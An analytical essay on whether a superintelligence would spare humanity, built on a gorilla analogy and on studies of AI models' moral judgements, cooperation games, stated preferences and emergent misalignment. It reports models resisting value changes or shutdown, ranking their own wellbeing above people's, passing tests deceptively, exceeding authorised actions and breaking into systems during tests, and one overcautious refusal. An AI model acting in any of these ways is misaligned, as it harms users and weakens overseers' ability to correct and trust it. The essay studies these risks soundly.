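*AI risk*, an essay on LessWrong, supports the claim about power by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees use basic wooden tools, while several billion humans have heavy industry. The essay attributes this difference to a brain "not much bigger" than a chimpanzee's, although a human brain is more than three times as heavy.

People became powerful through language, growing numbers and knowledge that each generation passed on to the next, not through large brains alone. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were probably no great threat to gorillas. This history offers little reassurance about machines, because a machine could start with everything people have written down and copy itself onto whatever hardware it found.

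A better reason for hope is that people would build the superintelligence, and could test it and turn it off while it was still weak. Gorillas had no say in how humans developed. The claim about power therefore depends on whether we build such a machine and let it act freely.

### A forest cleared for farmland

The claim about motive is harder to judge, because people don't treat all gorillas alike. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from several hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Rangers and vets protect them, and tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 each to spend an hour near them. Grauer's gorillas, in eastern Congo, have probably lost more than half their number since the mid-1990s, partly because war brought armed miners into the forest, and the miners hunted them for food. The two kinds of gorilla are about equally intelligent, so something other than their intelligence must explain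 why people treat them differently.

Suppose a company wants to turn 1,000 hectares of forest, where 20 gorillas live, into an oil palm plantation. The managers have nothing against gorillas. They expect a profit of $300,000 a year, but if they give no weight to the gorillas' welfare, they would clear the forest for a profit of one dollar. Once the trees are gone, some gorillas starve. Others wander onto nearby farms to eat bananas, and the farmers, who had nothing against them before the forest was cleared, shoot them.

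The managers will spare the forest only if they care enough about the gorillas to accept the loss. If they have nowhere else to plant, they must be willing to give up $300,000 a year, or $15,000 for each of the 20 gorillas. The table shows how this amount changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Yearly cost of sparing the forest | Concern needed per gorilla |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no other land | $300,000 | $15,000 |
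| Tourists would pay the company $200,000 to see the gorillas | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Empty land nearby would earn 5 per cent less | $15,000 | $750 |
| Tourists would pay more than $300,000 | None | None |
| The government would fine the company more than $300,000 a year | None | None |

A superintelligence that wanted land for power stations and data centres might treat a city as the company treated the forest. The gorillas could survive because they were profitable or because a government protected them. People might have neither protection if the machine could replace human workers and nobody was strong enough to punish it. Our survival would then depend on how much the machine cared about us and how much it would lose by sparing us.

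A machine that could collect the Sun's light would lose very little by leaving Earth its share, which is about half a billionth of the total. Even faint concern for us might then be enough to save us, but a machine with no concern would take that share too. The machine would also have to give up much more to spare us at the start, when Earth's land, mines and power stations were all it had. And people, unlike gorillas, might try to switch it off or build a rival, which would give it a reason to remove us even if it didn't want our land.

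### Other comparisons

Other comparisons are more hopeful than the one with gorillas, but each depends on a reason for good treatment that a machine may or may not have.

| Comparison | Why the stronger party behaves as it does | What a machine would need to behave the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and gorillas | People want the forest more than they care about gorillas | Goals that compete with ours, and little concern for us |
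| Mother and baby | The mother cares about her baby for its own sake | Deep concern for people |
| Humans and chimpanzees | People see chimpanzees as relatives | A feeling of kinship strong enough to outweigh its other goals |
| Humans and bees | People need bees to pollinate crops | A need for something that only people can supply |
| Humans and plankton | People rarely think about plankton | Goals that leave our surroundings alone |

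#### Mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, wants developers to give machines something like maternal instincts. He told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that a baby and its mother are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects any capable AI to try to stay alive and gain control, so he doubts that people could keep it submissive.

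A baby controls its mother only because she cares. If she walked away, the baby couldn't stop her. Hinton's example therefore keeps the gorilla argument's claim about power but adds a better motive. Mother rats look after their young too, so the example doesn't suggest that intelligence produces this motive. Hinton credits evolution. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that hormones reward a mother for nurturing and that she can't bear to hear her baby cry. He added that a machine's care would have to be unconditional, and that if one "AI mother" went rogue, only other AI mothers could restrain her.

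Hinton has kept to this idea, though modestly. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that in Toronto in 2026 he said developers must make AIs care more about us than about themselves, and called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far". In October 2026 he told a science festival in Tenerife why a machine that could rewrite its own code might still keep its concern for us. A tired mother may long to sleep through the crying, he said, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows her baby would suffer (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). This is a good answer, since a machine that cared about people would have as much reason to protect that goal as a paperclip maximiser has to protect its own.

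The hard part is making the machine care. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said in Las Vegas he didn't know how to do it. Mothers evolved to care because babies carry their genes, and a machine would have no such stake in us. Harrison Dupré also objects, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, that the science behind maternal instinct is weak, since many women don't bond with their babies at once but learn to over time. This objection is less serious, because Hinton's proposal requires only some reliable source of care. Adoptive parents show that people can love a child who doesn't share their genes.

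A mother's love is also selective. A woman can be devoted to her baby without caring about the chicken she feeds him. For Hinton's plan to work, the machine would have to regard everyone as its child, not just the people who built it or paid for it.

Some critics dislike the plan even if it would work. Egan reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li called it the wrong way to frame the problem, because people should keep their dignity and agency. Babies grow up and make their own decisions, but people cared for by AI under Hinton's plan might never be able to. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AIs. But if those relationships depended on mutual advantage, they would last only while we had something to offer.

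#### The machine's chimpanzees

*Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives a reason for hope that is closer to the claim that intelligence makes agents good. It argues that a sufficiently capable machine with enough knowledge will see humans as its precursors and identify with us, as we identify somewhat with chimpanzees, and that shared memories would strengthen the bond. The author also expects intelligent machines to want to preserve themselves, and concludes that machines that identify with us should want to preserve us too.

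The author pointed to Jane Goodall, who spent much of her life defending chimpanzees. Readers replied that her intelligence was probably not the reason, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. They also said that most people would happily trade away chimpanzees' welfare for things they care about more. The author answered that people have limited attention and must choose what to value, while a superintelligence could care about much more. But the gorillas in the forest died because the land could support either gorillas or oil palms, and more attention from the managers would not have changed that.

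Kinship can even be dangerous. American laboratories experimented on chimpanzees because their bodies are so similar to ours. A machine might also feel less kinship with us than we feel with apes, because we would have built it but would not be its biological relatives. One reader suggested that today's language models would be to a superintelligence what chimpanzees are to us, and that we would be more like gods, whom people often disobey.

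#### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Most species do not set out to destroy each other. People need bees, avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch among the herd. An optimist could argue that greater ability need not make destruction more common. A more capable machine would be better at destroying us, but also at cooperating with us or finding what it wanted elsewhere.

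This way of counting makes harmony look more common than it is among species that want the same things. Most pairs of species never meet, or neither has anything the other wants, so their peaceful relations are little evidence of how a conflict over land would go. When people wanted the same land as large mammals, or wanted to eat them, the animals often died out. We are more like those mammals than like plankton, because we live on land and use energy that a machine might want.

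Greater ability makes both bargaining and fighting easier, but, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stronger side has less reason to bargain when the weaker can't hit back. Adult geladas can hit back, since they have long fangs and can drive off a wolf that seizes an infant. Bees are a better example of safety without equal power, but we protect them because we have no cheap substitute for what they do. If small robots could pollinate almonds for less, bee numbers might fall as those of working horses did.

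### How machines differ from people

Even if gorillas are the right model for us, people may be the wrong model for machines.

#### Evolved drives

Boudry quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them. If people harm other species because evolution made us selfish and domineering, a machine without this history should treat us better.

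Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks machines are acquiring an evolutionary history. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits help them survive and spread. AI models differ from each other, new ones build on old ones, and those that do badly in the market fall out of use. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that are deceptive and seek power.

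Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce, and AI companies decide which models to develop and release in the same way. Customers want safe AI, just as passengers want safe planes, and flying has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines.

Domestication is a good description of AI development as long as people remain in charge of it. Boudry counts an animal as domesticated when humans control its reproduction. But according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Hinton believes AI systems are getting close to creating their own successors without human involvement. By Boudry's standard, such systems would no longer count as domesticated.

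Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Hinton warned in Tenerife of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. An AI that recognised a test might behave well only until the test was over, so developers who kept the models with the best results could end up selecting for the ability to pass tests. The comparison with flying is also too comforting, because engineers can learn from a crash and fix the other planes, but people might not get the chance to correct a mistake with a superintelligence.

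A machine without evolved drives would probably be less inclined to conquer for the sake of it. But the company in the example cleared the forest for profit, without any urge to dominate gorillas. A machine also doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being turned off because, as Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Evolution also gave people sympathy and parental love, and a machine that lacked our aggression might lack those too. The absence of evolved drives therefore makes a machine less likely to be cruel, but does little to prevent it from causing harm through indifference.

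#### Human writing and human design

People can influence machines in ways that gorillas never influenced us. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) warn against assuming that any AI will resemble us, but think it may be wise to build one that does. They suggest starting with the basic emotional drives that mammals share and letting the AI refine them by studying human literature, films and news. They also describe Russell's proposal for a machine whose only purpose is to fulfil human values. It would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from the choices people make.

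If this worked, it would make good treatment much more likely, and it is the most important difference in our favour. It could also go wrong without any ill will. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly identifies the family's pet as nutritious and serves it for dinner, because its designers failed to teach it why the family kept the animal.

A machine might also learn from us that the more intelligent are entitled to use the less intelligent as they like. Human writing includes recipes for chicken as well as appeals for compassion toward animals. Hinton told his audience in Tenerife that we think we are more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't consider them worthy of rights. A machine that learned this rule could apply it to people.

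But most people do not follow that rule. They put humans ahead of animals with the same mental capacities, and protect babies, who are less capable than many of the animals we eat. A machine that copied this preference would put humans first however stupid we seemed to it. The danger is that a machine might instead learn the more general lesson that everyone should favour their own kind, and conclude that machines come first. Experiments on today's AI models can suggest which lesson they have learned.

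#### What machines need

People kill animals mainly for food. A machine doesn't eat and would have no use for our skins, so it seems unlikely to subject us to anything like factory farming. But people also protect bees because they are useful, and Hinton told Zhao that his main worry is that AI won't need us once it is smarter than we are. Wild animals are therefore a better guide to our prospects than chickens. A machine that doesn't need people is less likely to exploit us, but may be more likely to push us aside for land, metal or electricity.

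#### Speech

We could tell a superintelligence exactly what would hurt us, whereas gorillas can't object to a plan to clear their forest. One reader of *AI risk* noted that cleverer creatures are better at communicating with less clever ones. For example, a person can convey some simple wishes to a dog, while a fish can explain nothing to an amoeba. A superintelligence should therefore understand us more easily than we understand gorillas.

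This would help us if the machine already cared about us, since it would be less likely to harm us by mistake, but a machine that didn't care could use the same skill to manipulate us. Egan reports Hinton's warning that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

#### A single case

Only one species has ever become powerful enough to decide the fate of most others. We can roughly estimate how much one case should change our minds. Suppose we begin with no idea what share of such powerful agents would treat weaker species badly, and consider every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that after seeing *n* cases, of which *s* went badly, the chance that the next one goes badly is

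(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Before any cases, this gives 1/2. If we count humans as one bad case, it gives 2/3.

Even this modest increase is probably too large. It depends on treating humans and machines as random draws from the same group, and our record as simply bad, although people have also saved whales and mountain gorillas. In an interview reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton called the new machines "alien beings". If he is right, no animal or human is a reliable guide to how they will behave.

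This objection doesn't refute the gorilla argument, which concludes only that a superintelligence *might* neglect or harm us. One example is enough to take that possibility seriously. To show that it probably would, one needs a reason to think the machine would care as little about us as the company cared about the gorillas. The objection applies equally to people who cite humans' growing protection of wildlife as evidence that machines will become kinder, since that trend also comes from one species, mostly in the last 150 years.

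## Whether more capable AI models behave better

Today's language models have learned from human writing, so researchers can examine whether they learned that people come first or that everyone should favour their own kind. Some researchers ask models moral questions or have them play economic games. Others ask which outcomes the models prefer, or watch how they behave while carrying out tasks. These measures need to be considered separately, because a con artist could answer moral questions well and still behave badly.

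### Agreement with human moral judgements

In an online experiment called the Moral Machine, people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The choice might be between an old man crossing legally and two young women crossing illegally. Researchers can work out from many such choices how much weight people give to nine features, such as whether the victims are humans or pets, how old they are and how many lives are at stake.

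bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put similar dilemmas to 52 AI models and measured how far each model's nine weights were from the human average. Among models that anyone can download, larger ones were closer to human judgements. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 models and settings. They ranged from 270 million to a trillion *parameters*, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The distance from human judgements, D, shrank as the number of parameters, S, grew:

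D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer to people (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). A model would have to be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance between models. Models that reason step by step before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

Bostyn and colleagues found no link in humans between intelligence and judgements about sacrificing one person to save several. Models may show a different pattern because they vary in ability far more than people do. The smallest models may fail to track where each person is standing. If so, part of the improvement in larger models comes from better reading comprehension rather than better ethics.

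Agreement with people also doesn't show that a model is right. On average, people slightly favour saving fit people over large ones and high-status people over low-status ones. Models in OpenAI's GPT-4 family chose to save the larger number of people more consistently than humans did, and slightly favoured large people over fit ones. The distance measure counts both differences as faults, although many people would consider them improvements. Newer versions of models did not reliably move closer to human judgements. When Anthropic updated two of its Claude 3 models, one moved closer and the other further away.

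The GPT-4 models also chose to save humans over pets more consistently than people did. This suggests they learned to put humans first, but none of the dilemmas included an AI they could save.

### Cooperation in economic games

Economic games come closer to measuring behavior because the model must choose between a larger payoff for itself and a better result for others. Two studies in 2025 suggested that models that reason more are less cooperative.

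*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Each model played the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game 100 times each. In the public goods game, each of four players either keeps some money or puts it into a pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar she contributes, so a selfish player keeps her money. The table shows how results changed from the ordinary model to the reasoning one.

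| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public goods | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

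The results for Claude are the easiest to interpret because Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while the other pairs of models may also differ in their training. With reasoning on, Claude cooperated about as much as it did without it, but gave away about a fifth less in the dictator game, where its partner could not respond.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps, and its cooperation rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent at 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and one list ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest. The fall may therefore partly reflect the instructions it generated about the purpose of the game.

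In groups that mixed GPT-4o and o1, reasoning helped o1 earn more than its more generous partners by free-riding on their contributions. But reasoning hurt o1 when it played only with copies of itself. Those groups earned an average of 740 points over ten rounds, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group whose members could not. Each group's contributions grew by 60 per cent before its members shared them. The four ordinary models had no free riders, defined as players who contributed five tokens or fewer. With the reasoning model o1-mini, 69 per cent of players were free riders.

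The same study also contains evidence that points the other way. OpenAI's o3-mini lets users choose how much it reasons, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This suggests that more reasoning doesn't always reduce giving, but the evidence is weak because there was only one run at high effort, and 30 per cent of the players in it were free riders.

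#### Newer models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no general fall in cooperation among newer models. The models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated 43 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 57 per cent for three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

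The newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner, who always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, but only 18 per cent of the time with one who tried to exploit them. In a game where cooperating is always the more profitable choice, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time.

These results fit the earlier ones if reasoning mainly helps models find the choice that earns more. Defecting earns more in a single round, while cooperating earns more over many rounds with a generous partner. Proto and colleagues found something similar in people, for whom intelligence helped most in repeated games.

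The last round is more informative about how a model treats a partner who cannot retaliate. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, but only sometimes if not. All three models are highly capable, so capability alone cannot explain the difference.

Affonso (2026) found the same split in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a larger study of 25 models and 38 games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but accepts that it may instead not apply the reasoning that leads others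 to defect.

Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models but rose across Google's. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned did. The exact figures need caution because most of the smaller models also played against each other, while the leading models faced only scripted partners, usually once per game. The trial counts for the two groups also add up to more than the total Affonso reports.

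#### How far to trust the games

The same model can look generous in one study and selfish in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but only 8 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, although this doesn't affect the game's strategy. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 per cent when it could see 80, while Google's Gemma 3 cooperated every time in both conditions.

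Models also have no use for the points they win, and their partners are usually scripts or other models, so defection harms nobody. A model that defects may be treating the game as a textbook exercise, much as a kind person can be ruthless at Monopoly, and one that cooperates may be repeating what its training taught it to say. The games show that reasoning does not generally make models more generous, but not how a model would treat a person it could really hurt.

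### What models say they value

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had them choose between the two by answering "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a score for how strongly the model seemed to prefer it, and checked how well these scores predicted the model's choices.

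More capable models had more consistent preferences. A model's preferences are inconsistent if it prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Such loops made up less than 1 per cent of sampled cases in the largest models. But consistent values can still be bad, as in Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. These results look quite different from those in which OpenAI's models chose humans over pets.

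#### From preferences to exchange rates

The method can make a mild preference look extreme. For each kind of life, the researchers fitted a curve for the utility of N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here b is the utility of one life, and a describes how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. To find how many American lives are worth one Japanese life, we set the two utilities equal and solve for N:

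N = e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a_US).

Suppose the two values of b differ by 0.46. If a is 0.2 for American lives, N is about 10. If a is 0.1, N is about 100, although the model's preference between one Japanese life and one American life has not changed. So a model whose answers depend too little on the number of lives will seem to value some people vastly more than others. The questions also didn't let the model answer that two lives are worth the same.

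*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) later studied which tasks models chose, instead of asking what they preferred, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with the setting it was working in. This makes it harder to say that the model has one fixed opinion about Americans.

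Preferences may also have little influence on behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that rankings fitted to the stated preferences of seven recent models correctly predicted about 94 per cent of further choices, but it also reports a gap between those preferences and what the models did. People can also fail to act on good values, as did the ethics professors who condemned eating meat but still ate it at dinner. Alarming and kind preferences are therefore equally weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

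#### Power and resistance to change

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models were more averse to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. The models' preference for other kinds of power did not rise or fall with capability. The first result is encouraging for people who would be weaker than such an AI.

More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as we would expect from Häggström's argument about protecting goals. Mazeika and colleagues stress that their results do not show current models actively resisting such changes.

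### What models do when they act

A model that works as an agent can send emails, run programs and spend money, so its mistakes affect real people. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, compared with 42 per cent for people. Even an agent with no bad goals of its own can cause this kind of harm if it does whatever its user wants without scruples. The victim is usually someone who isn't present and so can't object.

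Capable agents can also exceed their instructions. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their most capable models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

These events don't show that more capable models have worse motives than older ones. A weak model cannot break into a well-defended system, so its clean record is not evidence of what it would do if it could. Developers also give stronger models longer tasks and more access. A fair comparison would give models of different ability the same opportunity to do something harmful that all of them are able to do.

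#### The rate of harm and its amount

Even if capable models behave better on each task, they may do more harm in total. The number of harmful acts is

harmful acts per task × number of tasks.

A model that does harm less often can still commit more harmful acts in total if people use it more. Suppose an older model does something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks and carries out a million tasks a year, committing 1,000 harmful acts. Its successor does something harmful once in every 2,000 tasks, but it is so much more useful that people give it ten million tasks a year, and it commits 5,000 harmful acts. The developer has halved the rate, but would have had to cut it by 90 per cent to keep the total from rising.

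More capable models may also do more damage with each harmful act. If each of the successor's harmful acts did twice as much damage, the total damage would be ten times as great. The rate is the better measure of whether intelligence improves conduct, since a model does not become less ethical just because more people use it. But people who might be harmed have reason to care about the total.

### Separating ability from training

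After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They tend to put more effort into this with their strongest models, which most people use and which could do the most damage. A link between capability and good behaviour may therefore come from this training rather than from capability itself. The table illustrates the problem with invented rates of harmful answers.

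| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 40% | 40% |
| With safety training | 20% | 5% |

In this example, intelligence helps only by making safety training more effective, as the upbringing version of the claim predicts. The general tendency version predicts that large models should behave better even without that training. Someone who compared only the untrained small model with the trained large one would see a fall from 40 to 5 per cent and might wrongly credit intelligence with all of it.

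Myers and Everett did not test their view that safety training largely explains why more capable models make better moral judgements. Takemoto's results don't settle the question either. Once size was taken into account, release date did not help predict how closely a model agreed with people, which is weak evidence against steady improvements in training as the cause. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to show much. Takemoto also preferred models with further training, because models without it often give unusable answers.

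A few researchers have compared models before and after the further training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested how often models complied with attempts to obtain harmful text. Models trained on safer material from the start complied much less often than ordinary models. After a round of safety training, all the models looked almost perfectly safe, which the study calls misleading. Tests of finished models can therefore miss large underlying differences.

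*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested OLMo-3, an open model, before and after its further training. It compared the option the model judged right with the one it would choose when acting, sometimes with an incentive to choose badly. A gap between judgment and action appeared at both stages, which suggests that it comes at least partly from the text the model first learned from. That text contains many examples of people doing what they know is wrong. But before the further training, the model could only continue a passage of text, so the two results are not closely comparable.

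Affonso found that models from different companies were fairly similar in skills such as coordinating with a partner, but very different in how often they cooperated when they could gain by defecting. If cooperation came with strategic skill, it should have varied less between companies. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, though companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

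None of these studies covers all four cells of the table. To do that, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes from one family, each with and without the same safety training, on a test that even the models without safety training could take. So far, the results for AI models fit the upbringing version at least as well as the general tendency.

### When one bad habit spreads

Another way to separate ability from training is to take a capable, well-behaved model and train it on examples of bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an AI assistant wrote computer code with security flaws without warning the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of unrelated questions. It said that AIs should enslave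 humans, gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for Nazis.

In a further test, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and the same training did not have this effect. This suggests that in the original case the model learned to act like an assistant who would secretly harm a user, as well as to write insecure code.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 per cent. The damage can be hard to repair. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), average harmfulness scores rose from 1.30 to 3.21 after the bad training. Corrective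 training lowered them to 2.35, reversing less than half of the increase.

These experiments are among the best evidence that training affects a model's conduct more than ability does. A model that can still write fluent code and hold a conversation after a small amount of bad training has probably kept most of its intelligence, yet it behaves very differently.

They also suggest that a model's good traits are linked. If teaching a model one vice brings out others, teaching it one virtue might bring out other virtues, and developers would not have to cover every situation separately. But this would not show that more capable models behave better, because a model could have all of its virtues or all of its vices together at any level of ability.

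The traits aren't perfectly correlated, either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of bad behaviour as broad but uneven. The researchers who trained Llama on bad financial advice later adjusted its internal activity to make it more honest. The adjusted model scored up to 79 per cent on a test of honesty, compared with 56 per cent for the original model, but it still gave misaligned answers at least 20 per cent of the time.

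#### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill us all, call this research only minor good news in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on their book's website. They give two reasons why it may not apply to a superintelligence.

They doubt that the model has learned what goodness really is. It may have learned something that usually goes with goodness, such as respect for what most people approve of. They mention an older model, Llama 2, that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that it was unethical. A more capable model might have a better idea of goodness, as Takemoto's results weakly suggest. But even a small error in that idea could be disastrous if a superintelligence acted on it with all its power.

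They also argue that a model can have an idea of goodness without being motivated to act on it. A chatbot may say that people should not encourage someone's psychotic delusions and then encourage them itself. This is again the difference between moral judgement and moral motivation. A model can also slip from one character to another more easily than a person can. Betley and colleagues' experiment supports this objection as well as the hopeful idea. If training on 6,000 pieces of bad code can make a helpful assistant express admiration for Nazis, its good character was not firmly fixed.
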